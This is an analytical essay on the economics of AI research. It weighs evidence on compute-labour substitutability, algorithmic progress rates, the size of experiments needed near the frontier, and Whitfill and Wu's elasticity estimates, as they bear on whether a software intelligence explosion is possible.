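The shares span almost exactly the range that Ho and Whitfill guessed, 59% to 75%. The calculation treats every employee as a researcher and, for Anthropic, counts other costs as salaries, which understates compute's share. But it also counts final training runs as research, which overstates it. If we use Denain and Wu's percentages to remove those runs, compute for experiments is still about 70% of the total at both MiniMax and Z.ai.

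A company's size seems to make little difference to how it divides its compute between experiments and final runs, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research and development compute as MiniMax or Z.ai in the periods that Denain and Wu studied. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this, but much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, close to those at OpenAI and Z.ai.

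### Algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as the part of models' improvement that growth in training compute does not explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore becomes an error in the estimate. This problem has grown since 2024, because companies have published little about the compute used to train newer models.

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Some cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Others cover everything that makes a model better for a given amount of compute. The last column gives the return to research, r, that each estimate implies if research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

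| What the estimate covers | Algorithmic progress per year | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the scale of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, all sizes | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, as mentioned earlier, or about 2.5-fold a year. Even without the tenfold estimate, the implied return ranges from 0.4 to 1.1. If compute has a weight of two thirds and stays fixed, every estimate gives a discounted return below 1, and only the tenfold estimate comes anywhere near it, at about 0.7.

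These figures cannot show how far labour can replace compute. OpenAI's compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, and staff at leading laboratories two- to threefold. Research effort has therefore grown between two- and fourfold a year, whatever the value of ρ. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than that, so they cannot be used to work out ρ.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to several decades of US data on computing power and on people in computing occupations. They gave compute an exponent of 0.20, because about 80% of the value that research organisations produce goes to pay. Computing power doubled about every two years. With this exponent, that growth alone would double output every ten years, the same rate at which AI papers and patents grew.

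Performance on AI benchmarks grew faster. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, which their data don't capture because they assumed a constant share. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

The fit does not test σ, because Douglas and Verstyuk assumed a Cobb-Douglas function and took the exponent from data for a single year, 2017. An exponent of 0.20 for research organisations in general also seems too low for AI companies, which spend most of their research budgets on compute.

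### The argument from the range of past inputs

Greenblatt doubts, based on this record, that labour and compute are useful only in a narrow range of proportions. He roughly estimates that since AlexNet, compute for experiments has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude and labour by perhaps three or four. If the range were narrow, one of the two should have become nearly worthless, but laboratories kept wanting more of both.

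The compute figure seems conservative, because the largest training run grew by nine orders of magnitude. The staff estimates above begin only in 2022, so the labour figure is a guess.

We can make the argument more exact with a calculation of our own. It uses the CES function with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, and assumes that the inputs were in balance in 2012, so K and L both equal 1 in that year. Since then, compute has grown by a factor of 10^7 and labour by a factor of 10^3. Research effort is now

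F = [0.5 × (10^7)^(−0.4) + 0.5 × (10^3)^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

The first power is 0.0016 and the second is 0.063, so F is about 5,300 times its level in 2012. With unlimited compute the first term would disappear, but F would rise only to about 5,660. Laboratories would therefore already have 94% of the research effort their present staff could reach with unlimited compute, and 1% more compute would raise F by about 0.02%.

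A laboratory in this position that minimised its costs would spend about 2% of its research budget on compute. Real laboratories spend about two thirds. If the calculation were right, the last dollar they spent on salaries would produce about 80 times as much research as the last dollar spent on compute, and any laboratory that noticed could easily overtake its rivals.

Someone who believes in strong complementarity could reply that the inputs are in balance today but were out of balance in 2012. On that view, compute was the bottleneck in 2012, because it was 10^7 times scarcer than now and labour only 10^3 times scarcer. One per cent more labour would have added 0.02% to research effort, and even an unlimited number of researchers would have added only 6%. This implies that the people working on neural networks in 2012 could have achieved almost as much with a fraction of their number.

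The table repeats both calculations for other values of ρ. In the table, the second calculation uses a weight of two thirds for compute today, in line with actual spending, which makes the result for 2012 more extreme.

| ρ | Gain today from 1% more compute (balance in 2012, equal weights) | Gain in 2012 from 1% more labour (compute weight of 2/3 today) | Research effort in 2012 with unlimited labour, as a multiple of the actual level |
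|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 1.03 |
| −0.2 | 0.14% | 0.07% | 1.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.28% | 0.17% | 6.1 |
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.33% | no limit |

Even ρ = −0.2, the bottom of Forethought's preferred range, implies that unlimited researchers would have sped up AI research in 2012 by only 50%. So if one CES function describes the whole period, ρ is probably closer to zero than −0.2.

The point of balance could also lie between the two dates. With ρ = −0.4, equal weights and the balance point halfway between them, 1% more labour would have added 0.14% to output in 2012, and 1% more compute would add 0.14% today. Neither figure is absurd, so the range of past inputs alone doesn't rule out ρ = −0.4.

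The direction of change in spending is harder to explain. Under this halfway version, compute's share should have fallen from 86% in 2012 to 14% now, but it is about two thirds now and was probably lower in 2012. Even if computing cost a thousand times as much then as today, AlexNet's final run would have cost less than $3,000, and spending ten times as much again on experiments would still have come to less than a researcher's annual pay. One university group does not represent the whole field, but compute seems unlikely to have taken 86% of research budgets at the time.

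The fall in compute prices leads to a similar conclusion. If the trend that Douglas and Verstyuk describe continued after 2012, compute became about 130 times cheaper in 14 years. At Epoch AI's more recent rate, it would have become about 270 times cheaper. With ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71), a cost-minimising laboratory facing constant wages would have raised its ratio of compute to labour only 30- to 55-fold. The actual ratio rose 1,000- to 100,000-fold, depending on which rough estimates of compute and labour we combine. Higher pay for researchers would explain some of the difference, but at that σ, pay would have had to rise more than a thousandfold to account for a 10,000-fold rise in the ratio.

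Another version of the argument needs no value for ρ. Under constant returns, the gain from 1% more labour depends only on the ratio of compute to labour. If that ratio has risen 10,000-fold since 2012, a laboratory could multiply its workforce by 10,000 on today's chips before the ratio fell back to its 2012 level. If compute and labour are complements, each 1% increase in labour up to that point would bring at least as large a gain as it did in 2012.

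If 1% more labour would have added 0.2% to research effort in 2012, then 10,000 times today's workforce would raise today's research effort at least sixfold on today's chips. If it would have added a third of a per cent, the increase would be at least 20-fold. Anyone who thinks extra labour could at most double today's research effort must believe that 1% more labour would have added less than 0.08% in 2012.

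### Other explanations of the record

All these calculations assume that the same production function held in 2012 and today. But researchers changed their methods to use cheap compute. Nobody in 2012 had a way to turn 5 × 10^26 operations into a useful model. Researchers later found model designs that kept improving as they grew, which raised the value of compute in research, so γ in the formula would have risen over time. Labour and compute could then have been strong complements in any given year, even though laboratories absorbed an enormous increase in compute over 14 years.

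This explanation fits the rise in compute's share of spending. But if it is right, the record covers only the long run, in which, as Charles Jones suggested, people adapt their methods to the inputs they have. Compute became cheaper every year and researchers did not, so nobody had much reason to look for methods that used labour heavily. The record therefore offers little evidence on whether a laboratory with abundant AI researchers could find such methods.

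Compute and labour also grew together. If OpenAI's staff grew two- to threefold a year, they grew four- to ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the company's compute grew 17-fold. Its ratio of compute to labour therefore rose only two- to fourfold. The 10,000-fold change appears only when we compare today's companies with the researchers of 2012, who used different methods to build different kinds of model. Over periods short enough for methods to stay much the same, the ratio varies little more than the twofold range behind the estimates from manufacturing.

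Laboratories may also misjudge what they need. The researchers of 2012 may have spent too little on compute because they did not know how much it would help, in which case their small budgets are little evidence of its actual value. Laboratories might now spend too much on it. But Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai all spend more on research compute than on staff, even though Anthropic's compute budget is 20 to 30 times those of the other two. They may be copying one another, but it would be hard for them to overlook an error as large as the 80-fold one in the first calculation.

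It is also possible that the CES function is wrong to treat the inputs alike. Suppose more compute always helps, because a laboratory can run larger experiments, while labour can improve the use of that compute only up to a point. A simple function with this property is

F = K × L / (L + m)

where m is the size of workforce that gets half the possible value out of the compute. When L is much smaller than m, research effort rises in proportion to labour. When L is much larger, extra labour adds almost nothing, however much compute the laboratory has.

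A cost-minimising laboratory that spent a third of its budget on salaries would then have L equal to m, and unlimited labour could only double its research effort. In 2012, with a thousandth of today's workforce, 1% more labour would have added almost 1% to research effort. So researchers would have been very valuable in 2012 and compute would have been valuable throughout, yet the limit on what labour can add would be close today. Compute's share of spending would have risen from a half to two thirds, which is the right direction. The function also implies that if a laboratory kept expanding its staff and chips at the same rate, extra staff would eventually be useless. That is strange, but possible if there are only so many ways to improve an experiment.

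We chose this function for illustration, and nobody has estimated it, but it shows that the growth of compute since 2012 is consistent with a low ceiling. The record is strong evidence only against a CES function that does not change over time, has strong complementarity, and defines K as total research compute.

Total research compute may be the wrong measure. Researchers may learn mainly from near-frontier experiments, each of which uses a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest training run. The largest run's compute has grown about a billionfold since AlexNet, at least as much as compute for experiments, so laboratories may be able to run no more near-frontier experiments now than in 2012.

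Suppose their number has stayed constant and effective labour has grown only tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If ρ = −0.4 and the inputs were in balance in 2012, compute would now have a weight of 72%, close to its actual share of spending, and unlimited labour would raise research effort to only 2.3 times today's level.

The match depends on counting a thousandfold or greater increase in people as only a tenfold increase in useful labour. Otherwise, compute's weight would be at least 94%, well above its share at any of the three companies. But strong complementarity would still be consistent with the growth of compute if large experiments were scarce and researchers could not learn nearly as much from small ones.

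## Whether experiments must be close to the size of the largest models

Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, but only if its researchers can learn what they need from models of today's capability. If they can learn only from models near the size of the largest one, each experiment still takes the same share of the chips.

Forethought argues that the number of experiments, rather than compute itself, limits research. It expects better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the same amount of compute can run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. If so, both inputs grow during a software intelligence explosion, and the saturation view is wrong to assume that one stays fixed.

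In the variant of Jones's equation where algorithms also stretch compute, the conditions for explosive growth depend on how large experiments need to be. When labour and compute are complements, growth is explosive for any φ above 0 if better algorithms stretch both in full proportion. If the number of useful experiments stays fixed, φ has to be above 1. The required size of experiments therefore determines whether growth can be explosive when φ is between 0 and 1.

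### Counting near-frontier experiments

Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can run as

E = xK/T

where K is research compute, T is training compute, and x measures how well small runs predict large ones. If x = 1, researchers learn only from experiments as large as the final run. If x = 1,000, they learn as much from a run with a thousandth of the compute. A laboratory that spends equal amounts of compute on research and on final training can run one such experiment in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

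Denain and Wu's figures for the share of spending on final runs give rough values for real companies, if all the companies' other research and development compute counts as K.

| Company | K/T, by spending | E if x = 1 | E if x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.4 | 9 | 9,400 |
| Z.ai | 7.1 | 7 | 7,100 |
| MiniMax | 3.4 | 3 | 3,400 |

These are upper limits, because companies also use research compute to generate data and to train models that they never release, but the difference between the last two columns is still very large. A million AI researchers would have little to do at a company that can run nine informative experiments a year, but a great deal to design and interpret at one that can run 9,400.

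Better algorithms leave E unchanged. If A doubles, the research compute does the work of twice as much compute, but so does the compute for the final run. In the formula, A multiplies both and cancels out:

E = x(AK)/(AT) = xK/T

The experiments improve, but so does the model whose behaviour they have to predict.

If E replaces K in the CES function, the ceiling on research effort is proportional to E. On fixed hardware, the ceiling rises only if the laboratory shifts compute from training to research or if x increases. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, which assumes that AI systems are no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. Forethought suggests that researchers might learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute. If abundant AI labour raised x tenfold, the ceiling would also rise tenfold, and labour would have made up for scarce compute.

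A laboratory can also increase E by keeping the capability of its final model at today's level and training it with less and less compute as algorithms improve. T would then fall, and experiments close to the size of that model would need less compute. The laboratory would gain a larger AI workforce rather than a more capable one, and could later use its improved algorithms in a large training run. But it would then be relying on methods it had tested only on less capable models.

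### Would a shortage already have slowed progress?

Forethought also replies that the argument about near-frontier experiments "proves too much". In the decade before 2025, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If these experiments were the bottleneck, Forethought argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

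Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, while training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year. At these rates, and with x constant, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall by about a third each year.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that such experiments and labour are strong complements. If they were, and the number of experiments did not grow, research effort would have approached a ceiling. Efficiency could then have kept growing at a steady percentage rate only if φ were about 1, but the saturation view requires a lower φ.

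Under Cobb-Douglas, a need for near-frontier experiments can raise the estimated return to research. Ho and Whitfill estimate OpenAI's return at 0.96, assuming that effort grew mostly through compute. If the right input is instead the number of near-frontier experiments, and that number stayed constant, effort grew only through staff, at about 0.28 a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 1.1, by this figure gives a return of about 3.9. After the discount for a fixed number of experiments, the return is about 1.3, which is enough for an explosion. A need for large experiments therefore supports the saturation view only if extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of such experiments.

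One reply to Forethought is that the number may not have fallen. E depends on x as well as on K/T, and researchers may have raised x by getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. An increase in x of about 50% a year would have offset the fall in K/T. The trend at a single laboratory also differs from the worldwide trend. At OpenAI, near-frontier experiments probably became more plentiful in 2025, because compute for research and development grew while GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

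Forethought's critics also point to ideas that looked promising in small models but gave no gain, or did harm, in large ones. They say this is why developers test a new method close to the scale at which they plan to use it. One critic, who had no inside knowledge of a laboratory, guessed that the final tests use at least a hundredth of the compute of the eventual run, which corresponds to an x of at most 100. A researcher at a leading AI company said in an interview that his team follows a similar routine, testing an idea at several sizes and extending the trend. They never know whether the trend will hold, so the team has to keep training big models to find out.

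This argument also goes too far if it means that methods do not carry over from one scale to another, because almost none of the algorithmic progress so far would then be useful in much larger models. Developers still use the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, even though training compute has grown by many orders of magnitude since its introduction in 2017. The critics accept that gains accumulate, but say that each new one takes more resources than the last. Jones's equation already allows for this with a φ below 1, so it is not a separate reason to think that experiments must be large.

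### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt both sides' assumption that algorithmic progress comes from discoveries researchers make each year. They tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

They started with a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed prediction error. The components were the activation function, the way the model encodes word order, the normalisation of signals between layers, the learning-rate schedule, and the optimiser. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and the schedule made almost no difference.

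They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of network for text before 2017. At small scale, all the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each unit of text, brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

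The researchers then trained each kind of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. With ten times the compute, the part of the error that training can remove fell by about 19% in the Transformer and 14% in the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore widens as compute grows. It was 7.9-fold at the smallest scale they compared and 29-fold at a lower error within the range of their experiments. A Transformer without later changes to its components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so those changes seem to help about equally at every size.

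Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period could be as little as 20-fold. Over 11 years, that is about 1.3-fold a year for small models, compared with about 2.1-fold at the scale of notable models. Cunningham and colleagues put the figures from this research somewhat higher, at 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold, but these also show faster gains at larger scale.

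An earlier paper by Sanderson and colleagues separated advances that depend on compute from those that don't. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it found modest gains, such as 1.7-fold, from individual components and suggested that the switch to the Transformer might bring larger gains at larger scale. It put the gain from that switch at 20- to 50-fold at about 10^19 operations. Gundlach and colleagues get 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, so the two papers agree on the direction of the effect but not closely on its size.

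The direction of the result is much more certain than the 3,360-fold total, which relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference in slope between the two designs is 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations, the total ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out more recent gains from reasoning models.

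### What scale dependence does to the argument

If most gains grow with scale, measured progress can continue without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and never changes the method. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year because each model is larger than the last, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold. Near-frontier experiments could therefore have become too scarce to yield many new discoveries, even while the usual statistics showed rapid progress. This weakens Forethought's reply, which relies on algorithmic progress not having slowed.

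It also lowers the progress a laboratory could expect on fixed hardware. Once training runs stop growing, the part of measured progress that comes from their growth stops too. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the 1.3-fold annual progress of small models implies a return to research of only about 0.25. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a laboratory with today's chips, because it could still make discoveries that help at today's scale.

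The compute needed for small experiments also fell much more slowly than for large ones. Between 2012 and 2023, efficiency rose by a factor of 20 at 10^16 operations and by 3,360 at the scale of notable models, so each doubling at the larger scale came with only about 0.37 of a doubling at the smaller one. If this ratio held in future and researchers relied on small experiments, explosive growth with complementary inputs would require φ above about 0.63. The threshold is 0 when the compute needed per experiment falls in full proportion to efficiency gains, and 1 when it does not fall at all. Nobody has measured the ratio for the much larger experiments that laboratories run now, and it could differ.

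Gundlach and colleagues think a shortage of compute for large experiments would make methods of this kind harder to find, because an innovation that greatly improves large models may look unremarkable in small ones. Some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better, and a researcher who tested only small models would discard them.

Research on how to balance model size and training data shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and comparatively little on more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in proportion. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the earlier work, and partly to its parameter counting and training setup. As training runs get larger, following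 the old advice does less harm up to a point and then more, so an experimenter who stayed below that point would have seen little reason to change the advice.

The Transformer is a counterexample, because Gundlach and colleagues detected its steeper improvement with scale using eight Nvidia V100 chips from 2017 and three days of final experiments. Its advantage was already several-fold in tiny models, which also contradicts Erdil's stronger claim that most important innovations do nothing at small scale. But the researchers already knew which design had won and had years of advice on how to train it. A laboratory comparing a thousand untested designs would not know which trends to trust.

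### The compute behind individual innovations

Published research gives a more direct measure of how large experiments have to be. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, where it gave enough detail. The table compares some of his totals with the compute used in a large training run from about the same time. That run is GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, for the first four totals and Google's PaLM for the last.

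| Innovation | Year | Compute for all experiments (FLOP) | Share of a large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into units | 2016 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.1% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.6% |
| AdamW, an optimiser | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3% |
| RMSNorm, a normalisation method | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2% |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute part of a Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 0.02% |

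The shares cover all the experiments in a paper, so each experiment used even less compute. The Transformer, the innovation with by far the largest measured gain, took less than a hundredth of the compute that Google had used to train one translation system a year earlier.

A quarter of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors did not have to train a model to check that it still worked. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across machines, needed hardware with about 600 times the capacity that the Transformer's inventors used, but only for short tests.

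Compute for the other innovations grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The innovations therefore used a shrinking amount of compute relative to the largest runs. If useful experiments had to keep pace with the largest models, the two growth rates should have been similar.

Barnett also asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If his trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, still 10 to 100 times less than the largest models used in 2025.

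These numbers describe the size of experiments, not how many a laboratory can run. Testing one idea with as much compute as GPT-2 used would take very little, but testing a million ideas that way would take a lot. Barnett's totals also leave out failed attempts and earlier work, and they cover only the paper that introduced each idea. Other researchers may have used far more compute to show that it worked in large models. His list leaves out anything companies kept secret, and it gives a minor change the same weight as the Transformer.

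The evidence therefore fits a process in which researchers find ideas using little compute but need large runs to confirm them. More AI researchers could greatly increase the supply of ideas, but a laboratory could confirm only as many as its large runs allowed. Testing improvements separately at small scale cannot fully replace these runs, because the gains from different improvements overlap. How much the shortage of large runs would slow progress depends on how many promising ideas fail at scale, and laboratories do not publish that number.

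### Did growing compute shape the discoveries?

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that scale dependence can support a plausible case for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model for each case.

In the usual model, capability is C = A × T, so better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. They think the results of Gundlach and colleagues rule this out, and offer an extreme alternative:

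C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose training compute, T, is fixed at 10. As A rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 10 to 100. If A then jumps to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until training compute grows, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. In this model, an explosion on fixed chips depends on how far A is below T at the start, which nobody knows for real models.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers found methods that work at large scale because compute was growing. A developer who expects ten times the compute in two years has good reason to look for such methods, while one who expects no growth has neither a reason to look for them nor the means to test them. On fixed hardware, AI researchers might instead search for methods that make better use of smaller runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today. Economists call this kind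 of shift directed technical change. If it happened, past dependence on scale would be weak evidence about progress after compute stopped growing, and rapid self-improvement would remain possible.

Many university researchers had little compute throughout the period, and so had reason to improve small models, yet Gundlach and colleagues find only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations. But the study is poorly suited to finding methods that help only small models, because it tested components that later became standard in large Transformers and left out later versions of the LSTM. Many university researchers also had goals other than reducing the compute needed for pretraining. The slow progress of small models is some evidence against a quick change of direction, but it does not show how fast a laboratory would improve them if it put all its researchers on the problem.

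## Estimates of the elasticity from laboratories' data

The necessary size of experiments also affects how an economist should estimate σ, because it determines whether the scarce input is compute or the number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ both ways with data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. With compute as the input, they got 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, they got −0.10, which is close to perfect complementarity. They describe their work as the first empirical estimate for frontier AI companies.

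### How purchases reveal σ

An economist can infer σ from how much more compute per researcher laboratories buy as compute becomes relatively cheaper. If a cost-minimising laboratory pays a wage w for each researcher and a price p for each unit of compute, the CES function implies that

K/L = [γ/(1 − γ) × w/p]^σ

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

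An economist can plot compute per researcher against the relative price for many firms and years, and the slope of the line is σ. If σ is 2.58 and the relative price of compute halves, a laboratory buys six times as much compute per researcher, so it spends three times as much on compute for each dollar of wages. If σ is 0.5, the same fall in price reduces compute spending by about 30% relative to wages.

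The other version of the model replaces K with E = xK/T, the number of near-frontier experiments. Each of these costs more as the largest models grow, so training compute enters the equation:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, so compute per researcher has to grow in proportion to the largest training run. If σ is 1, training compute drops out of the equation and the two versions are the same.

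### Where the numbers came from

Whitfill and Wu needed five figures for each laboratory and year, and had to guess many of them.

| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (L) | Headcounts from PitchBook, a company database | Includes people who do no research |
| Training compute (T) | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up for each year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a firm released no major model |
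| Research compute (K) | A third of training compute | The same ratio for all firms and years |
| Wage (w) | Financial statements where available, otherwise job adverts, salary websites, visa records and news reports | Estimated for about half of the data |
| Price of compute (p) | Rental prices of chips at each firm's cloud provider, per operation | Guesswork about which chips each firm used |

The financial statements cover Google's DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other years, and for Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu looked up the salaries of mid-level research scientists and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. They also assumed that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025.

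The regressions use 27 firm-years, though the years the paper lists for each firm add up to only 25. Each firm has its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within firms over time, not from permanent differences between them.

### Two answers from one dataset

The table shows the main estimates of σ and the results of several checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Firm-years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
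|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The two models give different estimates because they imply opposite changes in relative prices. Over the period, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, while a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labour were complements, that share would have fallen as compute became cheaper. The raw-compute model therefore implies that the inputs are substitutes.

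In the other model, laboratories buy near-frontier experiments. These became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. The same rise in spending now looks like that of a firm that needs an expensive input and can't replace it with labour, so the model implies that the inputs are complements.

A negative σ is impossible in this model. It would mean that a laboratory bought relatively more of an input when that input's relative price rose, while producing the same amount of research. The laboratory could then have saved money by using either its old mix at the new prices or its new mix at the old prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore interpret the estimate of −0.10 as zero plus statistical error, which is consistent with its standard error.

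These standard errors understate the uncertainty. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, based on their judgement of how unreliable each variable was. This raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments. The 95% ranges are then about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, so the top of the second range just reaches the manufacturing value of 0.7. Standard errors that treat each firm as one cluster of related observations also tend to be too small when there are only four firms.

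The checks are less reassuring for raw compute than the paper implies. It calls all of them qualitatively similar to the main result, but from 2020 onwards the estimate is less than one standard error above 1. These years are the most like the present, and their data are consistent with substitutes, Cobb-Douglas or even mild complements.

Taken literally, both main estimates have strange consequences. With σ = 2.58 and a compute weight of two thirds, a thousand times the labour would produce about 170 times the research on fixed compute. A laboratory with no chips would still do about a sixth of its current research, which is hard to believe because AI researchers learn by training models. With σ = 0, a laboratory whose inputs were in balance would gain nothing from hiring anyone unless it could also run more large experiments.

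### The ratio of research to training compute

Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables. The technology publication The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this 1-to-3 ratio throughout. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and unreleased models, a figure Cunningham and colleagues also cite. That would make the ratio of research to training compute about 9 to 1, which is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu used.

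The likely reason is that OpenAI's budget counted many experiments as training. One reader of the first online version of Whitfill and Wu's paper noted that the reported 2024 training budget of $3 billion would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4. The same reader calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method implied about 1.3 × 10^25 operations of research compute for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, worth roughly $30 million, although OpenAI had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone.

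Whitfill and Wu replied that an error of this kind need not affect σ. If true research compute is always 27 times the figure they used, the logarithm of 27 goes into the constant and the slope stays the same. This is correct as long as the error did not change systematically as compute got cheaper. If the error grew tenfold while the relative price of compute fell by a factor of 100, the raw-compute estimate would be too low by 0.5, and if the error shrank tenfold over the same price fall, the estimate would be too high by 0.5.

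The fixed ratio is a more serious problem for the near-frontier model. If K is always a third of T, then E is always x/3, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not vary in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much.

The regression also has training compute on both sides. Since ln K equals ln T minus a constant, it explains ln T − ln L partly by ln T. It can therefore explain 98% of the variation in compute per employee without showing anything about how laboratories choose experiments. Any error in measured training compute also appears on both sides, which pushes the coefficient on ln T towards 1. Because training compute rose while compute became cheaper, this bias tends to lower the estimate of σ and may be one reason the estimate is negative.

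The same problem weakens an argument for preferring the near-frontier model. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on the price ratio, but the coefficient falls from 2.58 to −0.10. In the version they first posted, they said they would choose the near-frontier model for this reason, but that the argument was far from conclusive because an extra variable can make a wrong model worse. In the paper itself, they don't choose between the two.

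Perfect complementarity also conflicts with how laboratories hired. If σ were 0, a cost-minimising laboratory would keep its staff in fixed proportion to its near-frontier experiments, because any extra staff would add nothing. In this dataset the number of experiments at each laboratory is constant, yet Whitfill and Wu's own headcounts show staff at OpenAI and Anthropic growing two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024.

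The model is consistent with this hiring only if σ is positive. The model requires the coefficients on the price ratio and on training compute to add up to 1, but Whitfill and Wu did not impose this condition in their estimates. If the condition holds and the number of experiments is constant, the number of staff is proportional to the ratio of an experiment's cost to the wage, raised to the power σ. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If the cost of an experiment grew at that rate, wages stayed constant and staff grew two- to threefold a year, σ would be between about 0.55 and 0.9.

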